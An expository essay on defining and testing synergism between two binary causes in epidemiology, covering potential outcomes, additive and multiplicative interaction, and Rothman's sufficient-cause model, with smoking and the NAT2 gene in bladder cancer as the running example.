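# Synergism between two causes: definitions, tests, and their use on neural networks

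## Two binary causes and four possible outcomes

In everyday use, synergism means that two causes act together to produce one effect. In epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, two causes are synergistic when some mechanism for an outcome needs both of them. This narrower sense goes back to Kenneth Rothman's work of 1976. Rothman described such mechanisms as sufficient causes, sets of conditions that together guarantee the outcome. A second account starts from what would have happened to the same person under other circumstances. Epidemiologists use both accounts to ask whether two exposures, or an exposure and a gene, work jointly in producing a disease. The same question applies to an artificial neural network, whose output may depend jointly on two features of its input.

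One example is the effect of smoking and the gene NAT2 on bladder cancer. Tobacco smoke contains aromatic amines, chemicals that can cause cancer, and NAT2 encodes an enzyme that detoxifies them. Some people have a variant of the gene that makes the enzyme slow, so smoking should harm them more. Cohort studies partly support this. Teleka, Jochems and colleagues (2022), in *The interaction between smoking and bladder cancer genetic variants*, found greater harm for aggressive tumours but not for others. In the larger British sample of Pradhan, Jia and colleagues (2023), the additive interaction did not reach statistical significance.

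Even if smokers with the slow variant have the highest risk of all, this does not show that any of them fell ill only because both causes were present and would have stayed well with either one alone. Smoking alone might have caused some of the cancers, and the variant alone might have caused others.

### Four outcomes for one person

Let X1 stand for smoking and X2 for the slow variant, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. Let D be 1 if the person gets bladder cancer by age 80, say, and 0 if not. D11 is the outcome the person would have with both causes present, D10 with smoking alone, D01 with the variant alone, and D00 with neither. These four are the person's *potential outcomes*. Many authors call them counterfactual outcomes, because at most one of them matches what actually happened.

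Stated exactly, the question about smokers is whether anyone has D11 = 1 but D10 = 0 and D01 = 0. Each of the four outcomes can take two values, so there are 16 possible lists, or response types, and only some of them fit that description. The lists below belong to four imaginary people, because nobody could fill them in for real people.

| Person | D11 | D10 | D01 | D00 | Smokes | Slow variant | Actual outcome |
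|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | 1 |
| Carl | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | 0 |
| Dora | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | 0 |

Ada needed both causes to fall ill. Ben would have fallen ill from smoking with either form of the gene, but his medical record looks the same as Ada's. Carl is of the same type as Ada and is healthy because of a fast enzyme. His record looks the same as that of Dora, who would not fall ill under any combination of the two causes.

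A rule called *consistency* connects the left side of the table to the right. *General Theory for Interactions in Sufficient Cause Models with Dichotomous Exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) states as an axiom that setting a person's X1 and X2 to their actual values would leave the outcome unchanged. So for a person with X1 = 1 and X2 = 1, D equals D11. For Carl and Dora, who smoke and lack the variant, D equals D10.

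This matters whenever it is unclear what "setting" a cause means. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) borrows an example from the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, in which a heavy smoker dies of lung cancer at 54. How long he would have lived if lung cancer had not killed him depends on how that death was prevented. If he had never smoked, his risk of heart disease would also have been lower, and he might have lived a good while longer. If chemotherapy had saved him, the other damage from smoking would have remained, and he might have gained little time. Similarly, X1 = 0 might mean never having smoked or having quit at 40, and a study has to specify which.

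The gene is a harder case because nobody can assign a genotype to an adult. Höfler holds that in most contexts counterfactual reasoning cannot deal with the "effects" of sex, race, age or genotype, though he reports that the point is controversial. For NAT2, one can imagine the same person with a faster enzyme, while a similar change is harder to imagine for race. Anyone who writes D10 for a slow carrier is relying on imagining some such change.

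The notation also assumes that each potential outcome is a fixed 0 or 1, fully determined by the person and the two causes, and that one person's outcome does not depend on the causes present in other people. A later section relaxes the first assumption. The second can fail in vaccine trials, because vaccinating some people protects their neighbours. It is safer for bladder cancer, which is not contagious, although smokers do expose other people to smoke.

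By consistency, a person's observed outcome equals one of their four potential outcomes. The other three remain unobserved, however large the study is. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) explains it for a single cause, where one of two outcomes is missing. Höfler treats it as a problem of missing values. We can't recover the missing values for individuals, but under the right conditions we can recover averages.

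### Four risks for a population

The risk p11 is the share of a population who would fall ill if everyone in it had both causes. The risks p10, p01 and p00 are the corresponding shares if everyone had only the first cause, only the second, or neither. All four are averages of potential outcomes over the same people. A study instead observes the share of people who are ill in each of four different groups, defined by the causes they happen to have.

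Randomisation makes the two agree. Imagine a trial of two harmless exposures in which the flip of one coin decides whether a person gets the first and the flip of another decides whether the person gets the second. The coins know nothing about anyone's response type, so apart from chance each of the four groups contains the same mixture of types as the whole population. Then

P(D = 1 given X1 = 1, X2 = 1) = P(D11 = 1 given X1 = 1, X2 = 1) = P(D11 = 1) = p11.

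The first step uses consistency. The second holds because the coins make group membership independent of D11. The same two steps give the other three risks. Höfler calls such groups *exchangeable*, meaning that if one group had received the other's treatment, its outcomes would have followed the same distribution as the other group's actual outcomes.

Even a perfect trial can measure only the four risks. It can show that 40 people in 100 would fall ill with both causes and 20 in 100 with the first alone, but not whether those 20 are among the 40. The answer to the question about Ada and Ben depends on that overlap, and any test for synergism has to work without knowing it.

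No such trial exists for smoking, because no ethics committee would allow one. People sort themselves into smokers and non-smokers, and the groups may differ in ways that affect cancer. *Confounding* is the gap this creates between an association in the data and the causal effect it should measure. Suzuki works through an invented cohort with a single exposure, which 60 per cent of people have. The risk is 0.390 in the exposed and 0.300 in the unexposed, a difference of 0.090 and a ratio of 1.300. Because the example is invented, Suzuki can also supply the hidden potential outcomes: 0.414 of the whole population would fall ill if everyone were exposed, and 0.324 if no one were. The causal difference is again 0.090, but the causal ratio is about 1.278, so confounding affects the ratio but happens not to affect the difference. The observed difference matches the causal difference only for the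 population as a whole, since the causal difference is 0.050 among the exposed and 0.150 among the unexposed. A claim that a study is "unconfounded" is therefore incomplete without the measure and the population.

When randomisation is impossible, researchers adjust. A *confounder*, roughly, is a variable that comes before the exposure, varies with both the exposure and the outcome, and reduces the bias when one takes account of it. Suppose (the figures are made up) that a fifth of a population works with industrial dyes, another source of aromatic amines. Among smokers with the slow variant the risk of bladder cancer is 0.30 for dye workers and 0.10 for everyone else, and half of these smokers are dye workers. The observed risk in the group is then 0.20. That figure overstates p11, because dye workers are too common in the group. Weighting the two risks by the make-up of the whole population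 gives 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14. In general, for a confounder C,

p11 = the sum over all values c of P(D = 1 given X1 = 1, X2 = 1, C = c) × P(C = c).

The formula is right if the groups are exchangeable within each value of C and every combination of the two causes occurs at every value of C. The data can confirm only the second condition, because a confounder that nobody measured can't be detected from them. Höfler points out that adjusting for a candidate confounder can increase the bias if it leaves the groups more unequal in something that matters more.

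A study of two causes has two sets of confounders, and researchers often consider only one. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, imagine a drug trial in which the drug works better in people with one hair colour than in people with another. If the trial randomised the drug, this finding can guide decisions about whom to treat. It doesn't show that dyeing a patient's hair would change the drug's effect, because hair colour may only be a proxy for a gene. In *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* (2012), Knol and VanderWeele reserve "effect modification" for questions about changing one factor across groups defined by the other, and "interaction" for questions about changing both. Synergism concerns changing both, since D10 and D01 each describe a person with one cause present and the other removed. A study of smoking and NAT2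 therefore has to account for confounders of the slow variant, such as ancestry, as well as confounders of smoking.

### More than additive, less than multiplicative

Suppose all of that has gone well, and a study has recovered these four risks.

| | Second cause absent | Second cause present |
|---|---|---|
| First cause absent | p00 = 0.10 | p01 = 0.25 |
| First cause present | p10 = 0.20 | p11 = 0.40 |

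The first cause alone adds 0.10 to the baseline risk, and the second alone adds 0.15. If their effects simply added up, the risk with both would be 0.35. It is 0.40, so the causes interact, and their joint effect is more than additive. The additive contrast, p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, measures this excess, which is 0.05 here.

On a ratio scale, the first cause doubles the risk and the second multiplies it by 2.5. If the effects multiplied, the two together would raise the risk fivefold, to 0.50, but they raise it only fourfold. A researcher who works with ratios would therefore report a *negative* interaction from the same four numbers.

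Real data can also show a positive interaction on the additive scale and a negative one on the multiplicative scale. VanderWeele and Knol use lung cancer risks of 0.0011 for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.0067 with asbestos alone, 0.0095 with smoking alone and 0.0450 with both. The additive contrast is 0.0299, more than three times the largest of the first three risks. The risk ratio for both exposures is 0.78 times the product of the risk ratios for each alone.

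The disagreement is not a quirk of these examples. Suppose there were no interaction on either scale, so that p11 = p10 + p01 − p00 and also p11 × p00 = p10 × p01. Put the first equation into the second and rearrange, and the result is

(p10 − p00) × (p01 − p00) = 0.

One of the two brackets must be zero, so one of the causes does not change the risk. If both causes change the risk, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Without a stated scale, the claim that two causes "interact" therefore means little more than that each has an effect.

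Which scale to use depends on the purpose. Risk differences are the right guide for deciding whom to help first, because they show how many cases would be prevented. In the table above, removing the first cause prevents 15 cases per 100 people who have the second cause and 10 per 100 people who don't, even though the risk ratio is smaller in people who have the second cause (1.6 against 2). Likewise, if the asbestos figures reflect causal effects, removing asbestos would prevent about 36 lung cancers per thousand smokers and about 6 per thousand non-smokers, even though asbestos multiplies the risk by more in non-smokers.

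In practice, researchers have often chosen a measure for convenience. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces a multiplicative measure automatically, while an additive one takes extra work. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, in which 61 per cent of the studies assessed interaction or effect modification in some form and only one reported an additive measure. This is unfortunate for anyone interested in synergism, because the tests for it start from the additive contrast.

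An additive surplus of 0.05 is a fact about four averages and does not by itself establish that anyone is like Ada. Researchers use "interaction" for statistical claims about how risks combine on a chosen scale, counterfactual claims about what would happen to individual people, and mechanistic claims about how the causes bring about the outcome. The following sections distinguish these three uses.

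## Synergism as two causes in the same sufficient cause

Rothman's definition of synergism is a claim about mechanism. Rothman (1976), in *Causes*, presented a general model of causation meant to connect metaphysical notions of cause with the quantities epidemiologists measure. The model starts from the fact that most causes of disease do not produce the disease by themselves. For example, many smokers never get bladder cancer, so other factors must also be needed for smoking to cause it.

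In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) compare this to a light switch. Flipping the switch turns on the light only if the power is on, the wiring is sound and the bulb works. People think of the switch as the cause because it is usually the last condition to be met. They notice the other conditions when one of them fails, such as when the bulb burns out.

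### Component causes

Rothman defined a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that guarantees the outcome, where "minimal" means that no condition in the set is unnecessary. Each condition is a *component cause*. Epidemiologists often draw a sufficient cause as a pie with one slice for each component cause, and a disease usually has several sufficient causes.

In Rothman and Greenland's example, a head injury leaves someone with poor balance. Years later, this person walks along an icy path in the wrong shoes, with no handrail, and falls and breaks a hip. All of these conditions belong to one sufficient cause. A handrail would have prevented the fracture, even though many people walk without handrails and never break a hip, and many hips break where a handrail would be no use.

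Two causes are synergistic, in Rothman's sense, if they are components of the same minimal sufficient cause. They don't have to touch or act at the same time. The head injury and the ice are synergistic even though years separate them.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie had already described a similar idea in 1965. He proposed that what people ordinarily call a cause is an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The ice is insufficient, because people cross icy paths every day without harm. It is a necessary part of this set, because the other conditions would not have broken the hip without it. The set is unnecessary, because hips break in other ways, but it was sufficient for this fracture. Suzuki treats Rothman's component causes as INUS conditions. VanderWeele and Richardson find an even earlier, simple version of the model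 in an 1853 note on probability by Arthur Cayley. They add that designers of digital circuits use the same concepts and call a minimal sufficient cause a "prime implicant".

A sufficient cause has to consist of causes, so that bringing about its components would bring about the outcome. This is a stronger requirement than guaranteeing the outcome. VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Causation and Directed Acyclic Graphs*, imagine a sound that occurs when and only when someone blows a certain whistle. The sound guarantees that someone blew the whistle, but did not cause them to blow it.

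Synergism makes it impossible to divide a disease among its causes. Rothman and Greenland describe a trait called yellow shanks, which certain strains of fowl develop if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, because only one of them develops it. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, will blame the diet. Every case requires both the genes and the corn, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the trait is due to each.

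The same thing happens with rates. In another of their examples, the yearly rate of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people is 1 for those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. If these differences are causal, removing smoking from the last group would prevent 9 of the 12 cases (75 per cent), and removing alcohol would prevent 8 (67 per cent). These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some cases count towards both causes.

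The apparent strength of a cause also depends on how common the other components of its sufficient cause are. Suppose a cancer has only one sufficient cause, made up of smoking, the slow variant and a third condition that one person in ten has, regardless of their genes. Smoking then adds 5 cases per 100 people in a population where half carry the variant and 9 per 100 where nine in ten carry it, even though the biology is the same in both.

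### Nine classes of sufficient cause

A sufficient cause may require X1 to be present, require it to be absent, or not depend on X1. The same is true of X2, so there are nine classes of sufficient cause.

| What the mechanism needs | Settings in which it can produce the outcome |
|---|---|
| neither cause nor its absence | all four |
| X1 | both causes; X1 alone |
| not X1 | X2 alone; neither |
| X2 | both causes; X2 alone |
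| not X2 | X1 alone; neither |
| X1 and X2 | both causes |
| X1 and not X2 | X1 alone |
| not X1 and X2 | X2 alone |
| not X1 and not X2 | neither |

The absence of something can be a component of a sufficient cause, as the missing handrail was. In the bladder cancer example, "not X2" means having the fast form of the enzyme.

Each class also needs background conditions to complete it, most of them unknown. These may be other genes, past infections or anything else that smoking and the NAT2 variant do not affect. One class may cover many mechanisms with different background conditions, and a person is susceptible to the class if they have the conditions for at least one mechanism.

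A person is either susceptible or not to each of the nine classes, so there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Each combination fixes all four potential outcomes. For example, D11 = 1 if the person is susceptible to at least one of the four classes that can produce the outcome when both causes are present: those that need neither cause, only X1, only X2, or both. These 512 combinations produce only 16 response types. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) credits the mapping between the 16 types and the nine classes to Greenland and Charles Poole, who worked it out in the 1980s.

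Counting the combinations behind each type gives a very uneven result.

| The person would have the outcome in | Number of types | Combinations behind each type |
|---|---|---|
| no setting | 1 | 1 |
| exactly one setting | 4 | 1 |
| two settings that differ in both causes | 2 | 1 |
| two settings that differ in one cause | 4 | 5 |
| three settings | 4 | 17 |
| all four settings | 1 | 417 |

These counts are of logical possibilities and don't show how many people are of each type. Ada, who would fall ill only with both causes, must be susceptible to the class that needs X1 and X2 and to no other, so only one combination can explain her type. For someone who would fall ill in every setting, 417 combinations are possible.

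This is why Suzuki and Höfler call Rothman's model "finer" than the counterfactual one. Even a single cause gives three classes of sufficient cause, and so eight combinations of classes a person may be susceptible to, which Suzuki maps onto four response types. If we know which mechanisms a person is susceptible to, we can work out their potential outcomes, but we generally can't work out the mechanisms from the potential outcomes.

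Both models are more detailed than the data. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* (Lee, 2017) points out that the sufficient-cause model has nine unknown quantities, one for each class, while a study of two binary causes can measure only four risks. Without further assumptions, no study can estimate how common each class is. Assuming that no mechanism ever needs the absence of either cause would leave four classes, but that is a strong assumption to make about biology that isn't fully understood.

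### One list of outcomes, several explanations

Ben's type has five combinations behind it. He would get bladder cancer if he smoked and stay well if he did not, with either form of the gene, so his outcome always equals X1. The obvious explanation is that he is susceptible to a mechanism that needs smoking and has nothing to do with NAT2. However, it is a truth of logic that

X1 = (X1 and X2) or (X1 and not X2),

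and the right-hand side can describe different biology.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that smoke contains two dangerous chemicals. A slow enzyme lets the first build up in the bladder, while a fast enzyme turns the second into a carcinogen. Let A be a vulnerability to the first chemical and B a vulnerability to the second. There are then two sufficient causes:

- smoking, the slow variant and A;
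- smoking, the fast variant and B.

If Ben has both A and B, smoking will give him cancer whichever enzyme he has. His four potential outcomes are the same as if the gene were irrelevant.

But Ben does smoke and does have the slow variant. On this account, his cancer came from a mechanism that needed both, which is synergism in Rothman's sense. He would still have developed cancer with a fast enzyme, because the other mechanism would have caused it. Three of the five combinations that produce his type include the class that needs both X1 and X2. Knowing all four of his potential outcomes would not be enough to tell which combination is his.

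Smoking was enough to make Ben ill with either enzyme, so if we look only at him and list only smoking and the gene, the set containing the slow variant is not minimal on VanderWeele and Richardson's formal definition. Once we add the background conditions to the list, the first set needs the slow variant, because a smoker with A, a fast enzyme and no B would stay well. Such a person would be of Ada's type. Ada and Ben may therefore be susceptible to the same mechanism, and differ only in that Ben is also susceptible to a second one.

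Suppose that everyone with A also had B. Then this mechanism would produce nobody of Ada's type, and no study of smoking and NAT2, however large, could distinguish the two accounts of Ben. Researchers would have to intervene on something else, and might try a drug that neutralises the first chemical. If there are two mechanisms, the drug should protect Ben only when his enzyme is slow. If there is a single mechanism that doesn't depend on the gene, the form of the enzyme should make no difference to whether the drug works.

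Ben's case is not unusual. VanderWeele and Richardson prove that every list of potential outcomes fits some set of sufficient causes drawn only from the four classes that contain a pair. For each setting in which a person would fall ill, they posit one mechanism that needs exactly that setting. Even someone who would fall ill in every setting then gets four mechanisms, each involving both smoking and the gene. Two causes appearing together in *one* description that fits is therefore not evidence of synergism. VanderWeele and Richardson reserve the term "sufficient cause interaction" for two causes that appear together in some sufficient cause in *every* description that fits.

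Some synergism therefore cannot be detected by any such criterion. VanderWeele and Robins (2006), in *Biologic Interaction and Their Identification*, derived conditions for detecting synergism that are sufficient but not necessary, so a negative test does not show that synergism is absent. A different definition would avoid this problem. Pearce and Greenland report that Olli Miettinen, another epidemiologist, took synergism to mean that there are instances in which the effect needs both risk factors. Ada's case meets that definition and Ben's does not, whatever his biology. But the definition leaves out how Ben's cancer came about, which Rothman wanted to capture.

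### Two complete sufficient causes

Ben might also have the background conditions for two mechanisms that can operate side by side. One requires smoking, regardless of which variant of the gene he has, and the other requires both smoking and the slow variant. Because he smokes and has the slow variant, both could be complete. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, call sufficient causes redundant when one person acquires all the components of two or more of them. That person would have become ill even if one of the sufficient causes had been missing.

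If one mechanism was complete years before the other, the earlier one produced the disease and *pre-empted* the later one. If both became complete at the same moment, the disease was *overdetermined*. Gatto and Campbell explain that this happens when two mechanisms share a component and that component comes last. Ben has had the slow variant since birth. If his other susceptibilities were also in place before he took up smoking, smoking would complete both mechanisms at once.

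It is hard to see what could settle the question in that case. Gatto and Campbell use Rothman's test, under which a factor is a cause if, in at least one person, the disease would not have occurred when it did without that factor. If we apply the test to Ben's illness alone, smoking passes because it is part of both mechanisms. The slow variant fails because, without it, the other mechanism would have made him ill at the same moment. Yet the variant was part of a complete sufficient cause. The potential outcomes are the same whether we say that both mechanisms acted or that only the simpler one did.

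Redundancy also affects what studies find. In one of Gatto and Campbell's examples, the first mechanism needs an exposure and a condition U1, and the second needs two other conditions, U2 and U3. Each condition is independently present in 40 per cent of people. Among the exposed, 40 per cent have the first mechanism, 16 per cent have the second, and 6.4 per cent have both. The risk is therefore 49.6 per cent with the exposure and 16 per cent without it, a difference of 33.6 percentage points. This is less than the 40 per cent of exposed people who have the first mechanism, because the 6.4 per cent who have both would have had the outcome even without the exposure.

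The gap widens if the two mechanisms share a component. If the second needs U1 and a further condition U4, also present in 40 per cent of people, then 16 per cent of the exposed acquire both mechanisms and the risk difference falls to 24 points. If everyone with U1 also had U4, the risk difference would be zero, even though the exposure is a real cause.

Greenland and James Robins distinguish excess cases from etiologic cases. An *excess case* is someone who, without the exposure, would have stayed well until the end of the study. An *etiologic case* is someone in whom the exposure contributed to the disease when it occurred, even if another mechanism would have produced it later. Every excess case is also an etiologic case, but a comparison of risks can miss etiologic cases that are not excess cases. Suzuki takes into account the order in which mechanisms would become complete and arrives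 at 24 types of person for a single exposure. He concludes that epidemiological data generally cannot be used to infer the proportion of cases in which the exposure was the actual cause.

Lee rules out ties by assuming that, in a short enough interval, at most one class of sufficient cause becomes complete for any one person. That leaves ten types in the interval, one for each class and one for people who are immune. Lee considers this a fairly weak assumption, since a second mechanism can still become complete later, and different background conditions can arrive at strongly correlated times. The assumption is harder to justify when two mechanisms lack only the same component, which is the situation in which Gatto and Campbell expect overdetermination.

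### Must a complete mechanism always work?

A sufficient cause always produces the disease when all its components are present, and has no effect when any of them is missing. This may seem a poor description of diseases that some smokers get and others don't.

The usual defence of the sufficient-cause model is that we don't know all the components. Rothman and Greenland suppose that genes or earlier experience make some people susceptible to smoking, and they count these factors as components too. If one smoker in ten has the remaining components, one in ten will fall ill. We would predict the same figure if every smoker had a one-in-ten chance of the disease. Lee calls the model "partly deterministic and partly stochastic" because exposure causes the disease only when the unknown components are also present.

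The defence has some merit as a research strategy, because there often are further components to find. Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder that can cause intellectual disability. Rothman and Greenland point out that a suitable diet can prevent the disability, so diet must be one of its components, even though the disorder looks purely genetic. A doctor who had attributed the variation between patients to chance might not have looked for the role of diet.

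However, the defence is a weak argument that mechanisms really are deterministic, because it can fit any observation. Whenever a supposedly sufficient cause fails to produce the disease, a defender can say that a component was missing. Some critics prefer to define a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect, which lets them call smoking a cause of lung cancer without assuming that hidden factors determine the outcome in every case.

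Suppose one of the unknown components is a chance event, such as a random mutation that a cancer requires. If the mutation occurs independently of smoking, it can be a background condition, and the model works as before. If smoking makes the mutation more likely, the mutation cannot be a background condition, because VanderWeele and Richardson require that the causes under study leave background conditions unchanged. The background condition would instead have to be something like "this cell would mutate if the person smoked". If the mutation is truly random, it is doubtful that any such fact about the cell exists before the person smokes.

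"All or nothing" also applies to the causes themselves. Rothman and Greenland concede that "smoking" is too imprecise for a causal description, which should specify the type of smoke, whether it is filtered, how the person inhales, when the habit began and how long it lasted. Writing "a pack a day for at least twenty years" would make the component exact, but another person might fall ill after ten years, or only after forty, and would need a different component. A study that records every smoker as X1 = 1 may therefore treat two smokers as having the same component cause when only one of them has smoked enough to complete the mechanism.

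## Synergism as a pattern of counterfactual outcomes

In the counterfactual account, two causes are synergistic if at least one person's potential outcomes form a certain pattern. Unlike Rothman's account, this definition does not involve mechanisms. Epidemiologists disagree about which patterns should count, but there are only 16 response types, few enough to examine them all.

### The 16 response types

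The first column of this table shows when a person of each type would have the outcome. "Or" includes the case where both conditions hold. The last column gives the additive contrast for a single person of that type, D11 − D10 − D01 + D00.

| The outcome occurs with | D11 | D10 | D01 | D00 | Group | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any setting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | at most one cause | 0 |
| no setting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | at most one cause | 0 |
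| X1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | at most one cause | 0 |
| not X1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | at most one cause | 0 |
| X2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | at most one cause | 0 |
| not X2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | at most one cause | 0 |
| X1 and X2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | "and" | 1 |
| X1 and not X2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | "and" | −1 |
| not X1 and X2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | "and" | −1 |
| not X1 and not X2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | "and" | 1 |
| X1 or X2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | "or" | −1 |
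| X1 or not X2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | "or" | 1 |
| not X1 or X2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | "or" | 1 |
| not X1 or not X2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | "or" | −1 |
| exactly one cause | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | exclusive or | −2 |
| both causes or neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | its complement | 2 |

Ada's type is "X1 and X2", Ben's is "X1" and Dora's is "no setting".

The contrast is easier to interpret when rearranged as

(D11 − D01) − (D10 − D00).

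The first bracket is the difference smoking would make if the person had the slow variant, and the second is the difference if they had the fast one. For Ada the two differences are 1 and 0, and for Ben they are 1 and 1. The contrast is zero when smoking would make the same difference with either variant, that is, when D11 + D00 = D10 + D01. Six types satisfy this equation. Both sums are 0 in one type, 1 in four types and 2 in one type. In all six, at most one of the causes affects the person's outcome.

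In the other ten types, the effect of smoking on the person depends on which enzyme they have. Epidemiologists call these types *interdependent*. *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology* (Howard and Webster, 2012) compares this usage with the way toxicologists think about mixtures.

Because risks are averages of potential outcomes, the additive contrast of the four risks is the average of everyone's individual contrasts. If a population contained only the first six types, that average would be zero. A nonzero contrast therefore proves that at least one person is of an interdependent type. As Howard and Webster point out, a contrast of zero does not rule out such people, because their contrasts may cancel. Suppose a population consists of Ada and Eva, and Eva would fall ill with smoking, the slow variant or both. The risk is 1 with both causes, one half with either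 alone and 0 with neither, so the effects add up exactly. Ben and someone whose outcome always equals X2 would produce the same four risks.

A positive contrast, such as the 0.05 in the earlier table of risks, requires at least one person whose own contrast is positive. Five types of people have a positive contrast, including those who would have the outcome in every setting except the first cause alone. These people do not need both causes to have the outcome, so a positive contrast does not show that anyone is like Ada.

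### Recoding a cause as its absence

The NAT2 gene has slow and fast forms, and treating the slow form as "the cause" is a convention. Another researcher might let X2 = 1 stand for the fast form. Ada's biology would be the same, but her list of outcomes would change. She would fall ill with X1 alone and stay well with X1 and X2 together.

Recoding a factor can turn synergism into antagonism, as Miettinen (1982) uses these terms in *Causal and preventive interdependence*. Synergism means that some cases need both factors, and antagonism means that at least one factor can block the effect that the other has alone. Ada is an instance of synergism between smoking and the slow enzyme under the original coding, but of antagonism between smoking and the fast enzyme under the new one.

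Greenland and Poole (1988), in *Invariants and noninvariants in the concept of interdependent effects*, showed that this is a general problem. Miettinen's synergism and antagonism depend on which category of each exposure the researcher takes as the reference. Whenever both exposures affect risk in some individuals, the effects will look interdependent under some choice of reference. For example, in the original coding, either cause alone would make Eva ill and neither blocks the other, so Miettinen's definitions give no reason to call the effects interdependent. If we instead code the exposures as not smoking and having the fast enzyme, she needs both to stay well, which Miettinen's definition counts as synergism in prevention.

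Greenland and Poole's remedy is to group together the response types that recoding can turn into one another, and to rely only on properties that the whole group shares. If we allow either cause to be replaced by its absence, the 16 types fall into seven groups:

- the type that always has the outcome;
- the type that never has it;
- the two types that depend only on X1;
- the two types that depend only on X2;
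- the four "and" types;
- the four "or" types;
- "exactly one cause" and "both causes or neither".

Ada's outcome depends on both causes however we code them. That she needs the *presence* of both is true only in the original coding.

Additivity also survives recoding. If we replace X2 by its absence, D11 trades places with D10, and D01 with D00. The new contrast is

D10 − D11 − D00 + D01,

which is the old contrast with its sign reversed. If we recode both causes, the sign reverses twice and the contrast is what it was at the start. A contrast of zero therefore stays zero under any coding, and Greenland and Poole conclude that additivity of risk differences is an elementary criterion for independent effects. The sign is a different matter. A report of "positive interaction" between smoking and a gene is incomplete unless it specifies which form of the gene counts as 1.

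### Which patterns force two causes together

A theorem about sufficient cause interactions connects the counterfactual and sufficient-cause accounts. The term "sufficient cause interaction" comes from *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2008). The theorem relies on the idea of a *representation*, which is a list of sufficient causes and a record of who has the background conditions for each. A representation fits a population if each person has the outcome in exactly those settings where at least one sufficient cause is complete for them.

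In a sufficient cause interaction, the causes appear together in every representation that fits, and VanderWeele and Richardson prove when this happens for any number of causes. For two, the result is the following:

*X1 and X2 form a sufficient cause interaction if and only if at least one person has D11 = 1, D10 = 0 and D01 = 0.*

**If a person has the pattern, every representation that fits must include a mechanism that requires both causes.** Take any such representation. Since D11 = 1, at least one of the person's mechanisms is complete when both causes are present, so it can't require the absence of either. If it did not require X2, it would also be complete with X1 alone, and D10 would be 1. Likewise, if it did not require X1, D01 would be 1. Both outcomes are 0, so the mechanism requires both causes.

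**If nobody has the pattern, the causes can be kept apart.** In this case everyone with D11 = 1 also has D10 = 1 or D01 = 1. We can then build a representation that never puts X1 and X2 together:

- Anyone with D10 = 1 gets a mechanism that needs X1 and the absence of X2.
- Anyone with D01 = 1 gets a mechanism that needs X2 and the absence of X1.
- Anyone with D00 = 1 gets a mechanism that needs the absence of both.
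- Anyone with D11 = 1 and D10 = 1 also gets a mechanism that needs only X1.
- Anyone with D11 = 1 and D01 = 1 also gets a mechanism that needs only X2.

The first three mechanisms account for the outcome in every setting except the one with both causes, and the last two account for it there. No mechanism produces the outcome in a setting where the person would not have it, so the representation fits, which completes the proof.

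The background conditions in this construction are facts such as "would fall ill from smoking with either enzyme", which need not correspond to anything a biologist would recognise. The construction shows only that the potential outcomes are consistent with a description that omits the pair. The true biology may still contain the pair, as Ben's case showed.

One person with the pattern is enough to establish a sufficient cause interaction, whoever else is in the population, but adding other causes to the list can remove it. Suppose that smoking and the slow variant together make a chemical build up in the bladder, and that the build-up alone determines whether the person gets cancer. If we list only smoking and the gene, they form a sufficient cause interaction. If we add the build-up as a third cause that a researcher could set directly, smoking and the gene make no difference once its level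 is fixed, so the interaction disappears. VanderWeele and Richardson use an abstract version of this example. They also prove that the interaction remains if the original causes do not influence any of the added ones, because each added cause can then stay at its actual value while we vary the original two, and the person's outcomes follow the same pattern as before.

Only two of the 16 types, "X1 and X2" and "both causes or neither", have D11 = 1 and D10 = D01 = 0. The theorem also applies to absences, because an absence is a cause under another coding. This gives four possible pairs, with each cause either present or absent.

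| Pair | Required outcomes | Types that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | D11 = 1; D10 = D01 = 0 | "X1 and X2"; "both causes or neither" |
| X1 and not X2 | D10 = 1; D11 = D00 = 0 | "X1 and not X2"; "exactly one cause" |
| not X1 and X2 | D01 = 1; D11 = D00 = 0 | "not X1 and X2"; "exactly one cause" |
| not X1 and not X2 | D00 = 1; D10 = D01 = 0 | "not X1 and not X2"; "both causes or neither" |

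Six types therefore qualify for at least one pair. Only these types and the type that never has the outcome have a single possible combination of the nine classes of sufficient cause. The four "or" types do not qualify for any pair. Eva's outcomes could result from one mechanism that needs only smoking and another that needs only the slow variant, so they do not require a mechanism that needs both. However, 9 of the 17 combinations that could explain her type include a mechanism that needs both.

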